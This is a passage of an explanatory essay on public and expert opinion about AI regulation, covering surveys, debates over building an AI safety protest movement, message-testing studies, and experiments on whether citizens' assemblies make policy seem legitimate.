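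(1 − p) × 4.9 > 4,

or when p is below about 18%. Making people a hundred times richer instead raises the limit only to about 20%, because extra money matters less to people who are already rich. If incomes would have doubled without AI, the limit for the tenfold gain falls to about 8%.

Those numbers are made up, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to a wide range of scenarios and concludes that a benevolent planner with a realistic dislike of risk would avoid transformative AI in nearly all of them, unless it was almost completely safe. A member of the public who would turn down large benefits to avoid a small chance of extinction is making much the same choice as this planner.

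People may behave differently when competing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants took less care when they were losing. A person might vote for caution but cut corners at work, which is a reason for rules that bind every company.

### The gap between experts and the public

The Pew Research Center published its report on experts and the public in April 2025. The center had surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based experts, whom it found through AI conferences.

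| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| The government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

The second row suggests that different interests explain some of the gap. An AI researcher with rare skills and a translator whose clients have started using chatbots can both be right about how AI will affect them. The question about jobs is factual, but nobody can say yet which group is closer to the truth.

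Knowledge can't fully explain people's views of AI, because experts disagree among themselves. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. The women are unlikely to have been less optimistic because they didn't understand how AI works.

Self-interest can't fully explain the experts' greater optimism either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, against 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters, most of whom don't work in AI, were the most optimistic group, at 69.8%. The public was far more positive in this panel than in Pew's survey, perhaps because the institute recruited mainly people who had been active in earlier research.

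In the panel, experts and the public differed most on whether AI would make people better at difficult decisions. Most experts (58.3%) thought it would, but only 36.9% of the public agreed. They hardly differed on personal relationships, with 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expecting people to become worse at forming meaningful ones. If the public were merely frightened of new technology, it would probably have been more pessimistic than the experts about relationships too.

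The last row of Pew's table matters most for governance. Experts were just as likely as the public to fear weak regulation, even though they were more than three times as likely to expect AI to do the country good. Since most experts share the demand for regulation, officials have reason to doubt that it comes from ignorance.

### Opinions after a briefing

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to measure what people think after they have heard both sides. Respondents read a short briefing, rate arguments for and against each proposal, and then decide. Experts from each side check the text beforehand. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) report the first survey, of 3,610 registered voters, in *Artificial Intelligence*. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports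 the second, of 1,202 adults.

The main proposals covered AI systems that make important decisions about people, for example on loans, jobs or medical treatment. The government would test these systems before anyone could use them, audit those already in use, and be able to demand information about how companies had trained them.

| Support for | 2024: all | Republicans | Democrats | 2025: all | Republicans | Democrats |
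|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 81% | 76% | 88% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| Audits | 77% | 74% | 82% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training | 72% | 67% | 81% | 74% | 77% | 76% |

Overall support barely changed, but Republicans overtook Democrats. On testing, they went from 12 points behind to 3 points ahead, even though a Republican White House had just come out against regulating AI. Perhaps Republicans were more willing to give the government new powers once their own party was running it. If so, some of this support depends on which party is in office, although majorities of both parties backed all three proposals each time.

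In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 93% of people with postgraduate degrees supported testing, compared with 75% of those who had not gone beyond high school. If support for regulation came from ignorance, the less-educated group should have been more supportive.

The 2024 survey also covered catastrophic risk. Respondents were told in a briefing that some experts feared AI might become uncontrollable and that others thought this fear was exaggerated. About three quarters wanted the United States to help create an international organisation with intrusive powers over the largest AI projects.

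Respondents found many of the arguments convincing, including ones that contradict each other. In 2025, 83% were convinced by an argument that the government should not just react after AI has done harm, and 60% by an argument that it should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem, so at least 43% found both convincing (83 + 60 − 100).

This may be agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a survey proposes, or people may have thought that both sides had a point. Agreement bias alone probably can't explain the majorities. If 20% of respondents would have favoured any proposal, removing them from the 79% who supported testing would leave 59%, still about three times the 20% who opposed it. A stronger check would be to ask a random half of respondents whether companies should be free to release AI without government tests.

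The surveys also have the common weakness of not specifying the trade-offs. One argument for caution accepted "slowing down some innovation", and 84% of respondents found it convincing, but nobody told them how much innovation they would lose. Both surveys used opt-in online panels, as did Meta's 2023 forum.

### Ranking the risks

When people support every safeguard on a list, their answers don't show which one they think matters most. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans took part in an exercise that made them choose. Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), which OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to, describes the exercise. Participants saw two statements at a time about how to make AI safe and picked the more important one, and they could also add their own. Each statement's score was based on how often it won.

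The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second, with 66. The bottom statement, with 20, was a call to scrap regulations and let AI "run wild". When the organisers grouped the statements, those about oversight, understanding and governance scored higher on average than those about any particular risk. Among the risks, misuse worried people most. An American survey by GovAI (2019) had found similar priorities four years earlier, with privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation near the top.

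Participants wrote only 44 of the 136 statements, but all of the top five were theirs. This is evidence against the relevance claim, since the organisers had tried to cover the important concerns and participants still preferred their own wording. The evidence is modest because the top five were very broad, and hardly anyone would object to, for example, AI that is "used to help (not hurt) people".

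The organisers also removed statements they thought nobody could act on, including one that humanity "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", although a government could act on that. As in Meta's forums, participants could discuss how to manage AI but not whether to build it.

A statement that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it like nuclear weapons came third from bottom, with a score of 35. Eight months later, most of the Maryland respondents supported an international agency similar to the one that monitors nuclear energy. These results are compatible, because a statement with plenty of support can still lose most of its contests if people consider its rivals more important. But a campaigner could quote the Maryland result and an AI company could quote the low ranking, each claiming to speak for the public.

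### How firm are these opinions?

In a 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, while 70% wanted the government to regulate it the way it regulates food and medicines. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war. People can sensibly want rules for something they rarely think about, as most do for lifts and aeroplanes, but their support for regulating AI may not decide how they vote.

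Public opinion on AI regulation has been fairly steady, whereas loosely held opinions should change a lot from one survey to the next. The Maryland figures moved by only one or two points in seventeen months, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that Americans saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as they had in 2022. The general wish for regulation therefore looks solid. Forecasts and probabilities look much less so because they can change several-fold with the wording, and governments should be wary of relying on them.

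In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, as some critics of the AI risk communities think. The experiments had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, present harms remained the greater concern.

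This counts against one version of the tactical claim, that warnings about extinction would distort the public's view of AI by crowding out everything else. Most people can evidently worry about extinction and other AI risks at once. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, so their experiments can't show whether newspapers with limited space and legislatures with limited time would drop one subject to make room for the other.

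## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over taking AI risk to the public

Since ChatGPT came out, the AI risk communities have argued about whether to campaign in public. Most arguments against campaigning are tactical. Some arguments on both sides rely on a low opinion of the public.

### Going public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov polled Americans within a week and found that 58% to 61% supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. In May the heads of several leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It was now harder to argue that the public would dismiss the subject as science fiction.

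One of the main reasons for keeping quiet, the worry that publicity could start an AI race, had also weakened. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, so the worry had been justified. But by 2023 the race was under way, and silence could at most avoid speeding it up.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Yudkowsky and known for technical research, made the most striking shift toward addressing the public. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. MIRI then put policy and communication ahead of research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers. A book can explain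 an argument in depth, as the fidelity model recommended, but this one also had a very blunt title. In March 2026 Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco, which drew at most a couple of hundred people.

Other specialists had come to think the field was too closed. In 2024 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, 17 of them discussed the field's mistakes. According to Transformer, they mainly complained that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical, and a couple blamed effective altruists for neglecting public outreach in favour of technical work. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the field relied too much on fundraising and private deals. He said outsiders struggle to trust people's stated motives when the results look like "deliberate power-seeking". Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, compared the situation to people who were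 very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

These admissions are candid, but someone who finds the field insular doesn't necessarily want a mass movement. Publishing in ordinary academic journals would also make the field less insular.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Two weeks before the MIRI book came out, the policy writer Anton Leicht urged funders in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* to keep away from popular campaigns. Leicht doubted that many people would join a movement about loss of control alone. In Leicht's view, organisers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and these recruits could then take over the movement. Leicht expected the populist mood before the 2028 US election to make this more likely.

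A movement would also struggle to change its demands. Suppose campaigners had spent 2023 demanding a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since got more out of their models by using extra computing power after training, so the limit would miss part of the danger. Specialists can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but activists who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths. AI campaigners would find it harder to justify a new demand to their members because nobody can observe changes in the risk of extinction.

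Leicht's third worry was that organisers would discredit support that already existed. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thought public opposition had persuaded senators because it looked genuine. If AI safety funders had organised it, supporters of the ban could have called it astroturfing, a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. A senator cares much less about the votes of 5,000 activists than about whether millions of other people agree with them, and recruited activists are poor evidence of that.

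Finally, Leicht feared for the experts' reputation. Radical protesters can help moderates by making them look reasonable, but only if people can tell the two apart. AI safety organisations often share funders, so one group's behaviour could count against all of them.

This fear soon looked more realistic. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack, but press coverage still linked the group to it. Transformer replied that political organising gives angry people something better to do than attack executives. A single attack can't show whether campaigning makes violence more or less likely.

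The experts may have less reputation to lose than Leicht thought. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers gave up the trust academics inherit by building their own institutions outside universities. Akshyae Singh, who runs a training scheme for people making videos about AI safety, said the usual response outside Silicon Valley and Washington is "Who are you guys?"

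Leicht preferred narrow groups that each campaign on one issue for one set of people. Leicht's model was Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such a group is hard to capture because its members already want what it asks for.

### Polarisation

The main worry in *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that voters will divide into a party for AI safety and a party against it. The opposing party would then block new rules, and the supporting party would ignore any danger that did not suit its ideology. The post also argues that lobbying officials is faster than persuading voters, and that officials have dealt with asteroids and biological weapons without much public demand.

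Those precedents are not very reassuring, because no industry makes money from asteroids. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, has raised more than $75 million to influence American elections. Officials who want to regulate AI quietly will meet well-funded opposition.

AI safety had not become a partisan issue by early 2026. Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, both on the right, opposed the ban on state AI laws, while Soares and Yudkowsky had met the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. But campaigners take the risk of a partisan split seriously. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group had to avoid "at all costs" the polarisation that overtook climate change.

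### Which objections rely on a low opinion of the public?

The objections about capture, polarisation, astroturfing and guilt by association are tactical, because all four would be problems even if every voter were highly educated. A few other objections are closer to the deficit model.

According to the LessWrong post, most people will probably care about AI risk only once the harm is concrete and severe, which might be too late. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry that people judge risks by the examples they can remember. But the post includes a counterexample: climate activists built a popular movement around a risk that was mainly in the future.

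Leicht also thought a popular movement could not match a small group of specialists in technical awareness. This claim about knowledge is almost certainly true, but most legislators could not match the specialists either. In an interview with Transformer, Leicht went further and doubted that non-experts knew enough to contribute productively, adding that "people are just not that good at it". Transformer presents the quote as a remark about the public, though Leicht may have meant that experts are bad at explaining the subject.

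In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, predicted that passionate people with a "really bad" understanding of the situation would overwhelm any alliance with wider anti-AI groups. Nguyen's example was the dispute over how much water data centres use. Nguyen's complaint is about activists, who may be less open to correction than the general public.

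Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, told Transformer that some opponents of taking AI risk to the public are "very rude and dismissive", while others have the "slightly more reasonable" worry that the issue will become polarised. Rogers thinks many technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can understand complex topics. This evidence is second-hand and comes from someone sympathetic to protest movements, but it agrees with Grace's account of the objections people raised in 2022.

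Leicht's position is mostly tactical. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on AI risk, responded to the essay with "how dare you?" and accused Leicht of denying ordinary people the right to an opinion. Leicht replied that democratic engagement was "clearly important" but objected to building a movement strategically. Someone with that view has no obvious reason to oppose thirty citizens spending a few days on AI policy.

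### Why campaigners want public pressure

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, came to AI from animal welfare. Some animal charities negotiate with meat companies while others protest against them, and the companies offer the negotiators more because they want to avoid protests. In 2023 Elmore argued that AI safety had plenty of negotiators but hardly any protesters.

Elmore's answer to the problem of outdated demands was that campaigners should tell politicians what the public wants a law to achieve, and leave specialists and legislators to write it. "Pause AI" is simple and hard to misunderstand, and a pause would also limit the damage to jobs and the spread of misinformation. It puts the burden on companies to show that their systems are safe.

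Leicht thinks a vague demand is dangerous because politicians can satisfy it with a law that does nothing about the worst risks. Who is right depends on who drafts the law. Public anger gives safety specialists more influence if they help draft it, but if lobbyists do so instead, the law may only require a warning label.

Elmore accepted that polarisation was the biggest danger, and imagined Donald Trump endorsing a pause and turning all of his opponents against it. But she thought politicians would fight over AI whatever the AI risk communities did. Events have supported this view. By spring 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, mostly over water, electricity bills and noise. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI eventually, and that the groups that have organised by then will shape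 the result.

Populist anger about AI now exists without help from AI safety funders, which weakens the argument about capture. It also means AI safety campaigners who join in may be junior partners. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest, but the data centre campaigners also had something they could realistically stop.

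In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), Social Change Lab listed five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, an event that triggers action, leaders with a good story, resources, and politicians open to change. It thought people still liked their chatbots too much to be angry, and that AI had not yet caused a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Money was also short. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) estimated in *AI in on the march* that civic safety groups received less than 0.1% of global AI funding.

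The grievances have grown since then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that Americans' concern about AI has continued to rise, along with their fear of losing jobs to it. Campaigners can also cite a poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which 80% of American voters wanted humans in charge of AI with strong oversight and 10% favoured fast, lightly regulated development. But the first option sounds so much more responsible that the poll is weak evidence of how many people would join a protest.

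### Testing messages

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to interest the public in AI risk, has looked for subjects that might move people to act. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one. According to Futurion (2026), a survey the following year found Swedes even more pessimistic about AI's effects, although they expected it to improve health care.

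Seismic's press release announced that "the public is ready to mobilize". The later paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), is more cautious. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues acknowledge that respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but they think it could rise up the list through its links to things people already care about.

They give three reasons why warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement: people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. For example, something that doubles every four months will be 8 times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three years. Someone who extends the first year's growth in a straight line would expect only a 22-fold increase after three years.

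Psychologists have found all three tendencies in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in messages about AI. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that the barriers can be overcome, since people who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. In its simplest form, the score for a message in this kind of test is

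(times chosen as most likely − times chosen as least likely) ÷ times shown.

Each respondent answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that respondents chose 700 times as the most likely to move them and 1,050 times as the least likely would score −0.1.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results section places it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and second-worst in some other groups. Transformer later exaggerated the finding further by writing that existential risk was last on the public's list of AI concerns, though the test was about what would make people act, not what concerned them.

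A message could come last and still have plenty of support, as in the 2023 exercise that ranked statements about AI safety. Each theme had three messages, so one bad sentence could change a theme's average a lot. The mental health theme did poorly mainly because people disliked a line about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's average would have been about zero.

People may also be wrong about what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes research in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages about the climate. When the researchers tested different messages on 350,000 people, the urgent ones worked better.

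Social Change Lab ran a stronger test, which it had outlined in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It published British results in March 2026. The 3,467 participants read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index compares the harms with each other, so 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act on extinction. Over a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the researchers had evidence of what people did as well as what they said they would do.

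Extinction was a poor recruiting message in both tests. The results differed on how well jobs compared with other subjects, perhaps because only the British test included the environment.

### Is framing a new deficit model?

Trippenbach and colleagues reject the persuasion claim about extinction, since they don't expect explaining the argument to win people over. They suggest instead that much of the population, unlike members of the AI safety community, may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: "Much like LLMs, lots of people don't really have world models." (LLMs are the language models behind chatbots, and a world model is an internal picture of how things work.) Although Trippenbach and colleagues want the public involved, they state the competence claim more plainly than Leicht does in his essay.

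The paper begins with the policies its authors want, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and then looks for worries that could make the public demand them. Seismic's founder, Sander Volten, described five groups of people as "tinder-dry" and waiting for a spark, a metaphor better suited to mobilizing people than to hearing their views. The plan gives lay people little chance to contribute what they know, though nobody involved claims that they know nothing useful.

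This approach has a reasonable defence. The worries about children and jobs are people's own, and the researchers used surveys and focus groups to find out about them. All campaigns choose what to emphasise. If a new law makes companies test chatbots, a parent who wants safer ones gets what they asked for, even if the campaigner was thinking about extinction.

The defence is weaker for jobs, the most effective theme in the American test. A perfectly safe AI system could still replace a translator, and none of the policies that Trippenbach and colleagues list would prevent that. They recognise that a campaign about everyday harms could stall at measures such as age limits for chatbots. But the people it recruited might also feel cheated if the campaign succeeded.

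Sherman says openly that he cares mainly about extinction and takes "side roads" to reach that subject. He wants ordinary people to talk to their own communities about AI, because people trust their neighbours more than experts. McCoy thinks that people who protest about jobs may well accept the larger danger too: "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Singh says his parents can follow the argument about catastrophic risk when someone explains it properly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to unions, churches and town halls and "talking to them as equals", while admitting that the movement has an agenda.

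McCoy also wants campaigns to give priority to the people AI affects most. A reader of Transformer objected that this makes no sense for extinction, which would affect everyone. That is true of extinction itself, but the measures to prevent it would affect people differently. A long pause would be worse for a patient waiting for a new drug than for a healthy person whose job it protected, so they could reasonably disagree about it.

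Campaigners who talked to people as equals would be willing to change their plan after hearing them. If union members listened to the whole case for a pause and decided they would rather have faster medical research and money for retraining, the campaigners would have to take that seriously. De Simone told Transformer that PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A campaign group is entitled to set that condition, since nobody has to join, but a government can't learn from its membership what everyone else would choose after hearing both sides.

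## Does shutting the public out cost AI governance its legitimacy?

Critics of the deficit model expect AI policy to fail if experts and officials make it without the public. Experiments support part of this. People who lose a political argument are somewhat more willing to accept the result if a citizens' assembly took part and the government followed its advice. There is much less evidence that leaving people out has already harmed AI governance, because most reversals of AI policy so far have simpler explanations, such as a change of president.

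### Losing with and without a citizens' assembly

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. They then told respondents to imagine that the country had decided against their view. Some read that parliament had made the decision, and others that voters had in a referendum. In two thirds of the versions, a citizens' assembly had first studied the question and made a recommendation, which the final decision either followed or overturned. Respondents rated the fairness of the process, and their willingness to accept the decision, from 0 to 10.

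| Effect on people who lost | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly, advice overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The effect of 0.96 is 37% of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 64% of people who read about a successful assembly would rate the process's fairness above the average rating given by people who read about no assembly.

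The decision went against all of these respondents, so an assembly whose advice was followed had also disagreed with them. Germann and colleagues found that people were equally likely to change their minds about basic income in every version, so the assembly does not seem to have won acceptance by persuading them. It made a difference only to people with little trust in politicians, who are also the most likely to reject a decision.

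A similar experiment in Belgium found that an assembly can do harm. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders. Most read a mock newspaper article in which the Flemish government asked 50 citizens, chosen by lot, how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The citizens recommended two measures and, depending on the version of the article, the government adopted both, one or neither. The other respondents read that the government had decided without a citizens' panel.

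| Effect on a seven-point scale | Fairness | Acceptance | Trust in the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government adopted both measures | +0.64 | +0.45 | Not significant |
| Government adopted neither | −0.64 | −0.53 | −0.24 |

Even when the government adopted one of the two measures, ratings were between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than with no panel at all.

It is unclear why ignoring the citizens backfired in Belgium but not in Ireland. One possible reason is that the Flemish government had asked for the advice, so it looked insincere when it chose something else. In Ireland, respondents who were on the losing side with the assembly may have found it consoling that the assembly had agreed with them. Van Dijk and Lefevere also describe an earlier American experiment in which one player divided $20 and always kept $17. People who could speak to that player beforehand thought the player was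 less fair than people who couldn't speak did.

How often governments follow the advice therefore matters a great deal. The OECD found that governments had carried out all of the recommendations of about 4 in 10 mini-publics, some of them for 5 in 10, and none for 1 in 10. If the Belgian results applied everywhere, the average effect of a mini-public on perceived fairness would be

0.4 × 0.64 + 0.5 × p + 0.1 × (−0.64),

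where p is the effect of partial adoption. With p between −0.32 and −0.15, the average lies between 0.03 and 0.12 points, which is close to nothing. A Spanish study of citizen participation more generally found full adoption in only 1 case in 10 and partial adoption in 8. With those figures the average falls to between −0.26 and −0.12, so consulting people would on balance make decisions seem less fair.

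This is only a rough guide. Real assemblies often make dozens of recommendations, and a government that adopts 30 out of 35 may get more credit than one that adopts one out of two. But it is a reason for caution about *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies*, a summary in which the advocacy group People Powered says there is consistent evidence that people who merely learn about an assembly and its recommendations come to trust their government more.

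### Getting the result you want

People care more about what a government decides than about how it decides. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance by changing their procedures, because acceptance depends mainly on whether people like the outcome. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who wanted something else.

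In Flanders, the panel affected how fair people thought the process was, whatever they thought of the result. But when the government followed the panel's advice, the panel did not significantly increase willingness to accept the chosen measures among people who strongly disliked them, and those are the people whose acceptance a government most needs.

Explaining a decision may build more trust than describing how it was made. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, told 2,992 people in Finland about a real citizens' jury on climate policy. People who read the jury's recommendations and reasons trusted it more. Learning that university researchers had organised the jury, or that its members had heard from experts, made no difference to overall trust.

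*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 181 people on decisions made with AI's help. Participants on the losing side thought the decision was more legitimate if they could see other people's experiences. Some participants asked for reasons, including one who wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Another admitted to judging the process by its results: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

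None of these experiments tested an AI law. If their results carry over, people would widely accept an AI law that did what they wanted, even if a dozen officials had written it in private.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives some idea of what the public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to companies as regulators, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points in each case. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favours innovation and the market, is the furthest from public preferences, including those of Americans.

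They expect more compliance and trust when policies match public preferences. But respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so many people would probably put up with a law that was not their first choice.

### The French climate convention

In late 2018 the French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel tax because of the "yellow vest" protests. President Emmanuel Macron then set up a citizens' assembly, the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, spent about nine months working out how to cut French emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations.

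The convention made 149 proposals in June 2020, and Macron immediately rejected three of them, including a lower speed limit on motorways. According to a count cited by Germann and colleagues, the government eventually rejected 53% of the proposals, weakened or changed another 37%, and left about 10% intact. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law that parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours.

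When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. Macron's promise to pass the proposals on unfiltered made their disappointment worse. Governments often reject advice from committees without causing a scandal, but they don't usually make such a promise beforehand.

There is little evidence of wider damage. The members had more reason to be angry than anyone else in France, so their scores don't show what the rest of the country thought. Macron won re-election in 2022 and set up another convention that year, on assisted dying.

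The fuel tax is a better example for critics of the deficit model, because a public revolt forced the government to drop it. But the tax would have cost rural drivers money soon after the government had cut taxes on wealth, so many of them would have objected even after a year of consultation.

The convention's limited effect was not unusual. One paper in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026), a dissertation on climate assemblies, concludes that these assemblies can lead to more ambitious policy but rarely have. The best-known successes are in Ireland, where assemblies on other subjects prepared the way for same-sex marriage and legal abortion. Voters approved both in referendums, so the assemblies were not the only source of legitimacy.

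### Has AI policy excluded the public?

AI policy has mostly left ordinary people out. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares official consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and says officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. Apolitical notes that the EU's AI Act has no definitive provision for involving the public directly in its implementation.

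But this doesn't show that officials think little of the public. *Lost in Translation* attributes their reliance on specialists to the speed at which AI changes. Transformer says the AI safety field "excluded the public by design", but for what seemed like good strategic reasons. For AI, the link between a low opinion of the public and a lack of engagement is still conjecture, and strategic reasons explain much of the same behaviour.

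Some efforts to include the public may not have given people much influence. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel on AI and an earlier European Commission panel on virtual worlds. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they accuse both of "citizenwashing", or using citizens to make a policy look democratic without giving them a chance to change it. The consultancy Missions Publiques organised both panels, and both introduced the subject with demonstrations resembling a trade show. Members then made recommendations that mostly fitted existing EU plans to invest in the technology.

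Petit and Oleart accept that citizens may agree with a policy, but they object that technology companies had already lobbied heavily to shape it. The Belgian panel did depart from EU policy on at least one point, by wanting stricter treatment of deepfakes. Watching a panel at work also can't show whether it changed anyone's view of the EU, and most Europeans have probably never heard of either panel.

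It is also hard for a government to tell from polls which regulator the public would accept, because the results conflict. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of 2,000 American adults rated monitoring the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10 for importance. Asked who they would most trust to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Of the other answers, partnerships between countries, or between government and business, were the most popular. Yet in a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, cited in *Lost in Translation*, people preferred to let AI companies do the regulating.

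### What the insiders won, and what lasted

The insider strategy achieved a good deal in 2023 and 2024, when few voters were thinking about AI.

| Gain | What happened next |
|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023 | The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, dropping the word "safety" |
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | It survived a change of government, and became the AI Security Institute in 2025 |
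| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | They took effect in August 2025 |

The American order made companies tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft it. That year RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. In Europe, the Future of Life Institute lobbied for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, which the first draft had left out. A protest movement probably could not have achieved as much so quickly.

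The change of president is enough to explain why the executive order was revoked. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal it, and Trump did so on his first day in office, along with dozens of President Biden's other orders and actions. A president can cancel an executive order even if a citizens' assembly has endorsed it. Voters' dislike of the order's contents was not the cause either. In the 2024 Maryland survey, most Republicans supported government testing before release, which went further than the order did.

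Competition with China also made regulation harder to defend. Many Americans share their government's concern about it. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same proportion rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more. Politicians who put the race first are therefore not simply ignoring the public, though most of the public also wants oversight.

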